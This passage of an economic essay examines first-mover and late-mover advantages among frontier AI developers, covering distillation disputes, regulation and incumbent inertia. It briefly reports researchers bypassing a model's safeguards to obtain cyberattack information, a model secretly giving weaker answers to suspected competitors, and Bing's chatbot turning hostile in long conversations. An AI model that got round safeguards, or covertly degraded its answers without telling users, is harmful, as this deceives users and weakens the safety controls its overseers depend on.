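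| Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The private figure is probably closer to the truth, though it may be a little high. Private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and bugs in the hosting can lower those models' scores.

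Analysts disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. In the current era, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. In the forum analysis, the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. Epoch's estimates weakly support a growing gap, rising from an average of three months up to October 2025 to four months in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues' finding rests on only three eras, each with different tests, so the evidence for a growing gap looks somewhat better.

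Cloutier and colleagues warn against reading too much into scores. A newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, scores higher on their tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. A model can also match another's score and still trail the frontier. yaroslavvb (2026) calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4's release. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

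The lag may be longer in dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Axios takes this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink, but the release does not refute Amodei's estimate, since a model can do well on general benchmarks without matching its rivals at hacking.

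Differences in testing time distort these lags too. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that even if Anthropic finished training Mythos as early as mid-February, the release of Fable came only 114 days later. Suppose a front-runner tests for 114 days, a follower tests for 30, and the follower releases its model 146 days after the front-runner. The two models were then finished 146 + 84 = 230 days apart, and the follower made up almost three months of that gap by testing less, so some of what looks like free-riding is a difference in caution.

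### What a follower still has to pay for

Followers can't copy the front-runner's data centres. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that spillovers can offset a disadvantage that large. Distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold, but other kinds of spillover help well-funded developers about as much as poorly funded ones.

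Even a follower that knows how a new model works has to run its own training, which might take three months, and the front-runner keeps improving in the meantime. The follower usually has to experiment as well. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy the results. A model also can't learn broad reasoning from another model's answers alone. It typically needs large-scale practice by trial and error, so the follower has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training.

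Free-riding therefore favours companies that already have chips and researchers. This fits the evidence from other industries, where late movers that won had usually spent heavily.

### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with the model. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic said it identified Moonshot partly by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

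Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. It said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected its efforts to that model within 24 hours. The speed suggests that MiniMax had organised the work around following the frontier closely, although a customer that prefers the newest model would switch too.

Other developers made similar complaints. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone had prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it worked. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that, according to OpenAI, the campaign dated back to July and involved more than 15,000 users, a core group of whom OpenAI linked to Moonshot. It also reports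 that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models this way.

The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and they have not published the account records that outsiders would need to check their claims. The claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models is weaker still, because it comes from anonymous sources. Even if the counts of accounts and messages are all right, they don't measure how much the resulting models improved. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, whereas distilling R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion. Those 100 billion tokens would be enough to make a real difference if MiniMax used them well.

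Distillation itself is widespread and legal. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026) and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against outright theft of intellectual property. The developers mainly object to fake accounts and broken terms of service.

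Developers have also made copying harder. When a request to Claude Fable 5 looks like distillation, a weaker model answers it, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. On several later models, Anthropic encrypts the model's reasoning so that only the account that created it, or a linked one, can use it. This stops a distiller from moving its collection to a new account after a ban. Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent.

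If that is right, a front-runner can close off much of this route. But according to the same anonymous reports about Astra, the Chinese developers responded by turning to OpenAI, whose defences they found looser. A follower needs only one good model to learn from, so as long as several companies sell models of about the same quality, the least protected model limits how much any one company can gain by guarding its own.

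The surest defence is to keep the best model in-house or sell it only to selected customers. This leaves rivals much less to distil, but it also gives up sales, which are a large part of what a first mover hopes to gain.

### What free-riding does to the front-runner

If followers depend on the front-runner's outputs, they also depend on how quickly it releases models. If Anthropic had held back its new model for another month of testing, MiniMax would have had to keep learning from the old one. A cautious front-runner therefore loses less ground to a rival that distills its models than to an independent one. But the rivals most likely to take first place during that month have comparable compute and research of their own, so they would not have to wait.

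Free-riding can also make the front-runner do less research. Mansfield cites an argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow that a company has little reason to innovate if others can imitate the result for much less than it cost to develop. Suppose a research project costs $1 billion and earns an extra $200 million for every month that nobody else has the result. If rivals need eight months to copy it, the developer makes $600 million. If the developer expects them to need only four, it expects to lose $200 million, so it will not start the project, and the rivals will have nothing to copy.

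Arrow's problem is often milder in practice. The companies in Mansfield's study still launched products that rivals could imitate for two-thirds of the cost, mostly because they expected to profit even after imitators arrived. In a later survey by Mansfield, cited by Scherer (2015), companies said that without patent protection they would still have developed all but about 14 percent of the inventions they had introduced. Scherer attributes this largely to first-mover advantages. That is a problem for the hopeful argument of 2019, because if companies pay for research because being first is profitable, spillovers strong enough to remove that profit would also remove much of the reason to do the research.

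In AI the danger is greatest for expensive research whose results are easy to copy. Epoch AI names research costs as the main reason that AI companies are not yet profitable, and a follower that avoids some of those costs can charge less for a similar model. The front-runner may protect its lead by choosing projects whose results it can keep to itself, or by spending more on data centres, which rivals can't free-ride on. If it cuts back on research instead, the frontier will move more slowly and the followers will catch up.

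## Letting the first mover test customers and regulators

A late mover can also learn from the front-runner's launch, without paying for it, whether anyone buys the product and how regulators react. Askell and colleagues count these as two separate late-mover advantages. Both help a company avoid building the wrong product, though neither makes a product cheaper to build.

### What waiting is worth

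Suppose a product costs $100 million to develop and launch. There is a 40 percent chance that customers want it, in which case the first company to sell it earns $300 million. Otherwise it earns nothing. In millions of dollars, moving first is worth

0.4 × 300 − 100 = 20

A company that waits for a rival to launch spends its money only if the rival succeeds. If it can still earn $200 million as a late mover, waiting is worth

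0.4 × (200 − 100) = 40

So waiting is worth twice as much, even though a successful first mover earns $100 million more than a successful late mover. A company can therefore prefer to go second even when there is a first-mover advantage. The two options are worth the same if the late mover can earn only $150 million, and below that going first is better.

More generally, let p be the chance of success, V what a successful first mover earns, L what a late mover earns and C the cost. Waiting is better when

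p(V − L) < (1 − p)C

The left side is what the company expects to lose by arriving late, and the right side is what it expects to save by staying out of markets that fail. The expected saving shrinks as success becomes more certain.

| Chance of success | Value of moving first | Late mover must earn at least |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $20 million | $150 million |
| 60% | $80 million | $233 million |
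| 80% | $140 million | $275 million |
| 90% | $170 million | $289 million |

When the chance of success is 90 percent, a late mover that earns more than about 4 percent less than the first mover would have done better to go first. Demand for a somewhat better chatbot is now close to certain, so waiting to see whether customers want one is worth very little. Waiting is worth more for a new kind of product.

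The example also assumes that the late mover can keep all its money in the bank until it sees the result. A frontier developer can't, because it has to order chips and train models long before it knows how a rival's launch will go. Suppose it must spend $60 million of the $100 million in advance just to be able to follow. Waiting is then worth

0.4 × (200 − 40) − 60 = 4

which is less than the 20 it would get by going first. In this example, waiting stops being the better choice once the company has to commit more than a third of the cost in advance.

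### When everyone waits

No one learns anything until one company launches. In the original example, each company would rather launch than have nobody launch, but it would prefer that its rival do it. If waiting only delayed the profits, a company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would be willing to wait about seven years for its rival to launch.

Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, surveys the economic models of this problem. In one by Mariotti, the first company to adopt a technology reveals its quality to everyone else, and there is some chance that nobody ever adopts it. Real companies can certainly be slow. The basic oxygen furnace, a much better way of making steel, existed in 1949, but the first major American producer waited until 1964 to use it. By 1980 it accounted for 80 percent of American capacity. (Companies may also have been waiting for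 the furnace itself to improve.)

Hoppe's own model, in *Second-mover advantage in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty* (2000), combines this kind of waiting with a race. Two companies can adopt a technology that might raise profits, and adoption gets cheaper over time. If the chance of success is above a certain threshold, each company fears that the other will adopt first. Each then plans to adopt slightly earlier than its rival, which is called preemption, until going first is worth no more than following. Below the threshold, one company adopts when it suits it best, the other follows if the technology proves profitable, and the follower does better.

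A small fall in the chance of success can make both companies richer if it takes that chance below the threshold, because they then stop losing profit by rushing. In a related model, Hoppe finds that a company may want more evidence before launching when it has a competitor, partly because the competitor might run the experiment for it. Competition can therefore make companies wait longer, at least while they are unsure what the product is worth.

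It is less clear whether frontier AI favours moving first or waiting. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube modelled companies whose product improves while they wait to enter a market. If the improvement is free, they race to be first. If the research is expensive enough, they wait, and the second to enter does better. Frontier research is extremely expensive, which seems to favour waiting, but each company in that model enters the market only once. Riordan and Salant let companies adopt new technology repeatedly, as AI developers do, and found that if they compete on price, the same company preempts its rival every time.

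There is little evidence to settle this, and Hoppe says few empirical studies test these models directly. One is Genesove's study of American newspapers in the 1960s, which found that a paper was less likely to adopt the new offset presses if its only local competitor had closed. This suggests that some papers with a competitor bought their presses early to get ahead of it.

### What rivals learned about customers

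The obvious test case in AI is ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 showed that many people would use a general chatbot even though it often made things up. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard followed in March.

Google had already spent much of the development money on its own chatbots before it learned how customers and regulators would react. The main benefit of waiting was that it avoided the embarrassment of a public failure, but only briefly. In February, an advertisement for Bard included a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

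OpenAI gained the most, reporting 800 million weekly users in October 2025, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini, Bard's successor. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so the real gap was wider. Google had still built a large business from second place, but its search engine and phones helped, and a smaller follower would not have had them.

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, went differently. The startup Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 and attracted enormous interest, but when researchers at Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks, it clearly succeeded at only three. Anthropic released a preview of its own agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and by that November it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI released a similar tool within two months of the preview, and Google did so within four.

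Anthropic arrived eleven months after the pioneer, Cognition, and did better. Lessons from the customers of Cognition's product, Devin, probably weren't the reason, because the underlying models improved a lot during those months and Anthropic built its own. Cognition did not fail either, and investors valued it at about $10 billion in 2025.

OpenAI, the first mover in reasoning models, learned from a follower. It hid the full reasoning of o1 and offered the model only to paying customers. DeepSeek's R1 was free and showed its reasoning, and DeepSeek's app reached the top of the American App Store within about a week. By the end of January 2025, OpenAI had given free users a reasoning model, and in February it began to show more of the model's reasoning. Since developers keep launching new versions, a first mover can also learn something from a follower's launch.

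In all three cases, some rivals followed within a few months, so they must have done most of the work before they could see the result. A successful launch also removes the reason to wait. If the second company in the example earns $200 million but the third earns only $120 million, then once the first launch succeeds, each follower has $80 million to gain by coming second rather than third. Uncertainty about demand can delay a race, but companies can then rush just as much to be second.

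### Why pioneers of medical devices wait longer

In regulated industries, the first company may have to find out what the regulator wants. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016), the economist Ariel Dora Stern measured this burden for high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, which companies can't sell in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Using approvals from 1977 to 2007, she compared the first device in each FDA product category with the next company's device in the same category.

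The pioneers spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a device to market. In an earlier version, part of *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), she puts the delay at 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, which implies a period of only about three to four years.

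Drugs show the opposite pattern. Stern cites a study by Carpenter and colleagues in which the second drug in a market took about a week longer to approve than the first. The average approval times in her own data also differ:

| Average approval time | Drugs | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.5 months | 18.1 months |
| First of its kind | 19.3 months | 22.5 months |

Stern found that the first device in a new FDA category took longer to approve even when the FDA already knew the technology. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, first won approval in 1984, for example, and later designs got categories of their own. Once Stern accounted for whether a device was first in its category, the novelty of its technology explained no additional delay.

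The main problem seems to have been that neither companies nor the FDA knew what a good application looked like. Drug trials follow a standard sequence, but knowing how to test a pacemaker is little help in testing a breast implant. Stern cites Acorn Cardiovascular, which thought in 2002 that its heart device was close to approval. The FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

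For nine kinds of device, the FDA later published the criteria it would use, and approval times for the companies that came afterwards fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. But coming second did not guarantee a company clear rules, because the criteria could take years to appear. The FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent in 2002 and published its criteria in 2008, when five companies had already applied and four had approval.

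Companies seem to respond to these costs. Firms short of money made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of pioneers than of followers. Another chapter of Stern's dissertation looks at the outside experts who advise the FDA. Those with financial ties to companies in the industry were 18 percent more likely to vote for a new device, mainly because they supported devices from those companies' competitors. Stern thinks they may have been helping a rival go first so that their own company's device would be easier to get approved.

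Delays like these could matter more in AI than in medicine, because leads are much shorter. A seven-month review that applied only to the first mover would last several times as long as the typical lead of about seven weeks. Until recently, though, AI developers could launch without a regulator's permission, so they could win customers before facing any suspensions, fines or lawsuits.

### The first legal bills in AI

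Italy's data protection authority acted first against ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on the data. OpenAI cut off access in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

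Rivals could learn from this what European regulators would ask about, but not all of them avoided trouble. Google had to postpone Bard's European launch in June 2023 because Ireland's regulator wanted more information about privacy. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, almost two years after its order to OpenAI. The annulled fine also shows that followers can be wrong to treat a first penalty as settled law.

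In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A company starting now could learn from that ruling and buy and scan its books instead.

But Anthropic was not the first to build a large language model or to sell a chatbot. It paid because of how it acquired its books, and other developers had collected their training data long before the ruling. Developers months apart in capability might be equally exposed to lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and by then most of the leading developers had trained models on similar material. The court's guidance mainly benefits companies that started years later.

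Anthropic could afford even the larger amount. It raised money at a valuation of $183 billion in the same month, so the settlement came to less than 1 percent of the company's value. If being early helped Anthropic reach that valuation, the settlement was not a strong reason to have waited.

The EU's AI Act is a better example of regulation becoming clearer. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, restrict a model or fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

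These powers apply to all the leading developers at the same time. A developer might learn how strictly the Commission reads the law by waiting for the first fine, but if it already sells its models in Europe, it has to comply in the meantime.

### Why the US government stopped Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of a government stopping a first mover in AI came in June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and it became the most capable model available to the public. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and its more powerful sibling, Mythos 5, for everyone.

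According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* adds that the researchers had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, Anthropic warned that the same standard would essentially stop every developer from releasing new models.

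Fable returned on 1 July after being unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic had first added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to an older model. While Fable was unavailable, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best model people could use, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*.

So far this fits the late-mover argument. Anthropic released a more capable kind of model, discovered by accident what the government would not accept, and lost usage to a rival while it fixed the problem. The nineteen days were also a large part of the seven-week lead.

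The next developer also faced restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the public launch would follow on 9 July. The restricted launch therefore lasted about two weeks, compared with Anthropic's 19 days offline. OpenAI's delay was probably less damaging, since taking a product away from customers is worse than making them wait for it.

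OpenAI may not have learned much from Anthropic's trouble. A source told Axios that OpenAI had started working with the government on the release before Anthropic withdrew Fable (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Fortune (2026) linked the restricted launch to an executive order of 2 June, a week before Fable came out, which directed agencies to build a system for vetting models. The government was therefore already moving towards reviews before anyone had found the flaw.

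Anthropic's bad relationship with the government is another possible explanation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. He also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A company on better terms with the government might have fixed the same flaw quietly. The episode is good evidence that a launch can reveal what a government will tolerate, but weaker evidence that Anthropic suffered because it went first.

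### When first movers help write the rules

Going first can also give a company influence over the rules. After the standoff, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its models. Bove reports that Anthropic also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of safeguard failures and a shared plan for responding to them. Anthropic hoped this would become the basis for "systematic rules for the whole industry".

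A company that helps design a scoring system can favour tests that its own product already passes. A follower has to meet the finished standard and may have to pay for staff and tests that the pioneer didn't need when it started. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government control over releases could lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies bend the rules in their own favour, and that only a few models might be approved. Stern's research allows for a similar advantage in medicine. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, she suggests that companies work with the FDA very early to help it develop its standards.

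In Europe, the leading AI developers also took part in drafting the code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Hundreds of academics, civil-society groups and smaller companies took part as well, so it would be wrong to say that the first movers wrote it.

The AI Act also gives older models more time to comply. Under Article 111, a general-purpose model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027, while a newer one must comply from the day it is released. In principle this rewards speed, because a developer that released its model a month before the cut-off gained two years.

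The extra time did little for frontier developers, because by 2026 the models that still qualified were out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If the exemption had been valuable, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to release the model a week earlier. The exemption also applies to models rather than companies, so OpenAI's years of experience did not give its next model any extra time.

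Whether regulation favours the first company or the second depends on how regulators introduce the rules. If a regulator decides what to require while reviewing the first company's application and then publishes those requirements, as the FDA sometimes did, followers benefit. If it exempts existing products or adopts the leaders' own standards, the leaders benefit. If the rules apply to everyone from the same day, entering first matters much less, although a large developer can still spread compliance costs over more customers.

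### Learning from a rival's accidents

A launch also reveals safety problems that testing missed. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them in long conversations. Within days, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. Any rival could then add long conversations to its tests without suffering the same embarrassment.

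Fable's launch was informative in the same way. Besides the flaw that Amazon found, the model had a safeguard that secretly gave weaker answers to people Anthropic suspected of working on competing models. Developers noticed within hours, and AI Central's *Grounded* reports that Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to tell users whenever another model was answering. Other AI companies could see that customers who might accept an open refusal would be furious about a hidden one.

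The chance to learn from a rival's safety record gives a company a reason to delay that is unrelated to demand or the law. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models companies that may wait for this record. How much a follower can learn depends on what becomes public. According to AI Central, the order against Fable gave no specific details of the security risk. A rival could guess from the news that it should test its defences against hackers, but could not check its own model for the same flaw without knowing the method.

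Problems also take time to appear. Bing's behaviour and Fable's flaw came to light within days, so even a rival a month behind could have learned from them. But Anthropic didn't have to pay for the books it pirated until two and a half years after it launched Claude, and by then its rivals had trained several generations of models.

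## Flexible assets and organisations

The last late-mover advantage that Askell and colleagues list is "more flexible assets and structures". They cite a 1996 article by the management scholars Joseph Gilbert and Philip Birnbaum-More on the timing of innovation. The idea is that a company that arrives later has made fewer commitments, so it can respond better when the technology or the market changes.

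### Why established companies are slow to change

Lieberman and Montgomery trace incumbent inertia to three causes. A company may have invested in equipment for an older technology, be reluctant to launch products that would take sales from its existing ones, or have an organisation that is too rigid. For example, American Viscose, which made rayon, failed to see that polyester could replace rayon.

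A newcomer never has cheaper computing than an established company that makes sensible choices, even if the established company owns older chips. Suppose the old chips cost $1 in electricity and upkeep for each unit of work, while new chips cost $1.20 including the purchase price. The established company keeps using its old chips at $1, and the newcomer pays $1.20. If a later chip lowers the full cost to $0.80, both should buy it. The newcomer does have unspent money, which matters if the established company borrowed so much for its old chips that it can't afford new ones.

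A company's fear of harming its existing products depends on what its rivals do. Suppose a chatbot would earn $3 billion but reduce a search company's existing profits by $2 billion. The search company would gain only $1 billion by launching it, while a newcomer without a search engine would gain the full $3 billion. Once a rival has launched a chatbot and the search company is losing those profits anyway, it has much less reason to delay its own.

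Rigid organisations are harder to explain, because the people in them are often very good at their jobs. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish changes to a product's parts from changes to how the parts fit together.

| Type of change | Parts | How they fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Improved | Same | Better blades for a ceiling fan |
| Modular | New | Same | Digital dialling in a telephone |
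| Architectural | Mostly the same | New | A portable fan |
| Radical | New | New | Central air conditioning |

Once an industry has settled on a design, companies organise their teams around its parts. The people who make a fan's motor learn what the people who make its controls need to know, and stop passing on the rest. Engineers with a familiar problem start with the solutions that worked last time. These habits save a lot of time, but they also contain forgotten assumptions about how the parts fit together. One carmaker's usual methods for designing a hood had always worked with the old steel, although no one knew quite why. When it used them in the 1970s to design a hood in a new, lighter steel, the hood shook with the engine.

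An architectural change is therefore easy to miss, because the company still has an expert on every part and thinks it understands the new product. Xerox invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier, but when competitors brought out small copiers in the 1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to sell it. Sony used technology licensed from RCA to enter the American market with a similar radio.

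Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the industry that makes machines for printing circuit patterns onto chips, using data on every development project from 1962 to 1986. The industry went through four architectural changes, and each time a new entrant took the lead. They chose the industry partly because it offered several such changes, so we can't infer from it how often leaders fail elsewhere.

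Some broader evidence comes from a study of 45 office products and consumer durables by Srinivasan and colleagues, which Lieberman and Montgomery describe. Pioneers that had also sold the previous generation of the product survived for less time than pioneers that had not, as one would expect if old commitments hold a company back. But a company can also switch too early. In another study of chip-printing machines, Adner and Kapoor found that companies that entered a new generation early did badly when the masks and chemicals they needed from other suppliers weren't ready.

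### Buying chips later

A late mover can also save money on hardware, because computing gets cheaper. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives that rate for AI chips. Epoch AI has since found that Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is an improvement of 49 percent a year over nine years.

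As with better algorithms, the savings compound. At 35 percent a year, which lies between the two estimates, computing capacity that costs $10 billion today will cost 10 / 1.35² ≈ $5.5 billion in two years. The savings are much smaller over the delays between frontier developers. The median lead among them was seven weeks, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

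| Delay | 30% a year | 35% a year | 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | $9.7 billion | $9.6 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 4 months | $9.2 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 2 years | $5.9 billion | $5.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

A developer that buys seven weeks after its rival saves about 4 percent. In practice the improvement comes in steps as new chips go on sale, so a few late buyers will save far more and most will save nothing.

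The real saving is also smaller, because chips are only part of the bill. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) warns that its own figures leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, and that they show theoretical peak performance. Suppose $6 billion of the $10 billion goes on chips, and the other $4 billion goes on buildings and power equipment that don't get any cheaper. After two years the total is

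6 / 1.35² + 4 ≈ $7.3 billion

so the saving falls from 45 percent to 27 percent.

The late buyer also goes without the computing in the meantime. In the simpler example, where the whole $10 billion goes on chips, the early buyer's capacity would cost $5.5 billion to replace after two years, so it has in effect paid $4.5 billion for two years of use. If the chips earned more than that after running costs, it was right to buy early (ignoring interest). It may also have had to buy early, if early contracts were the only way to get enough chips and power.

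The saving is mostly irrelevant to a developer deciding how long to test a model, because the developer bought its chips before the tests began. Falling chip prices may even give it a reason to hurry. At 35 percent a year, $10 billion of chips loses about $250 million of its value in a month, and a developer that planned to use them to run the new model for customers will want to start selling it.

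### Google

Google is the obvious example of inertia in AI. It had the transformer and a working chatbot long before ChatGPT, but released its own chatbot four months after OpenAI did. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left, several of them to start companies. Google was in much the same position as RCA, with the parts of the new product already in its laboratories. It also had a search business to protect, since a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements.

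But some of the delay was caution. Google executives told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a startup because wrong answers would damage its reputation. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was an excuse. If it was sincere, OpenAI was more flexible partly because it had less to lose from a chatbot that gave false answers. A newcomer's flexibility may then make a race on safety worse, since the established company has to keep up with a rival that has less reason to be careful.

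Google changed quickly after ChatGPT's release. It merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model that December. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer. By December 2025 the latest Gemini was good enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", three years after Google's managers had declared one over ChatGPT.

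Inertia helps explain why OpenAI had an opening, but Google recovered by using assets it already had rather than by being flexible. It had enormous profits, and it could put Gemini in front of people who already used its search engine and phones. It also had its own chips, which it had been developing for about a decade. Epoch AI gives one of them, the TPU v6e, as its example of the best performance per dollar available, while most buyers pay Nvidia's high margins. Google's early investment in hardware gave it cheaper computing than most of its newer rivals had.

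### Meta, xAI and Apple

Meta spent two years building its AI strategy around Llama, a family of open-weight models. Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025. That June, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI group. Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join. In April 2026, it replaced Llama with a new family called Muse.

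Meta, a company with tens of thousands of employees, changed its AI leadership, research staff and main model within a year. This is hard to reconcile with strong organisational inertia, although it doesn't show that the new strategy was good. Money and talent explain the change better than flexible assets do. Mark Zuckerberg's control of most of the shareholder votes probably also helped, because he didn't have to persuade many people.

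The best example of a flexible newcomer is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It had no older product to protect and no old data centres. In 2024, by its own account, it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. It brought in gas turbines to avoid waiting for a full grid connection. In February 2025, less than two years after its founding, it released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of the time on many tests.

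A larger company with more procedures might well have taken longer to build the data centre. But xAI used H100s, which its rivals were also buying in huge numbers, so starting late did not give it better hardware. xAI also raised about $12 billion in 2024 and hired experienced researchers from other developers. Flexibility probably explains some of its speed, but an equally flexible startup without that money could not have built anything on that scale.

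Apple kept its assets flexible by staying out of the contest for the best model. It trains its own smaller models, and in 2024 it arranged for its assistant, Siri, to pass some questions to ChatGPT. In March 2025 it postponed a more ambitious version of Siri. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Apple's total capital spending was about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year, compared with about $91 billion in 2025 for Google's parent company.

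Apple is the clearest of the four cases because it can change supplier without writing off tens of billions of dollars in data centres. Renting a model works for Apple because it earns its money from the more than two billion Apple devices in use. A company without those customers would gain little from renting the same model. Renting also leaves Apple dependent on a competitor in phones, and it works only as long as several developers will sell access to good models.

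### When the leader makes the change itself

Franco and colleagues point out that a new generation of a product can put pioneers and late movers on an equal footing again. Reasoning models were such a generation. They were also arguably an architectural change in Henderson and Clark's sense, because developers kept the transformer and the same chips but changed how training and use fit together. If inertia were strong in frontier AI, the leader should have been slow to adopt them.

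Instead, OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Google and Anthropic followed within about six months. DeepSeek gained a great deal from the change but did not displace any of them. In February 2025 Altman said that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without this kind of reasoning, so the company was ready to replace its main product line about five months after the new one appeared.

Inertia might be weaker in frontier AI than in copiers, because the same chips can train many kinds of model and developers build new models so often that their teams have little time to settle into fixed habits. But the transformer has lasted since 2017, and no frontier developer has yet had to replace it. A successor that ran badly on today's chips would be a much harder test of incumbents' ability to adapt, and newcomers might benefit greatly.

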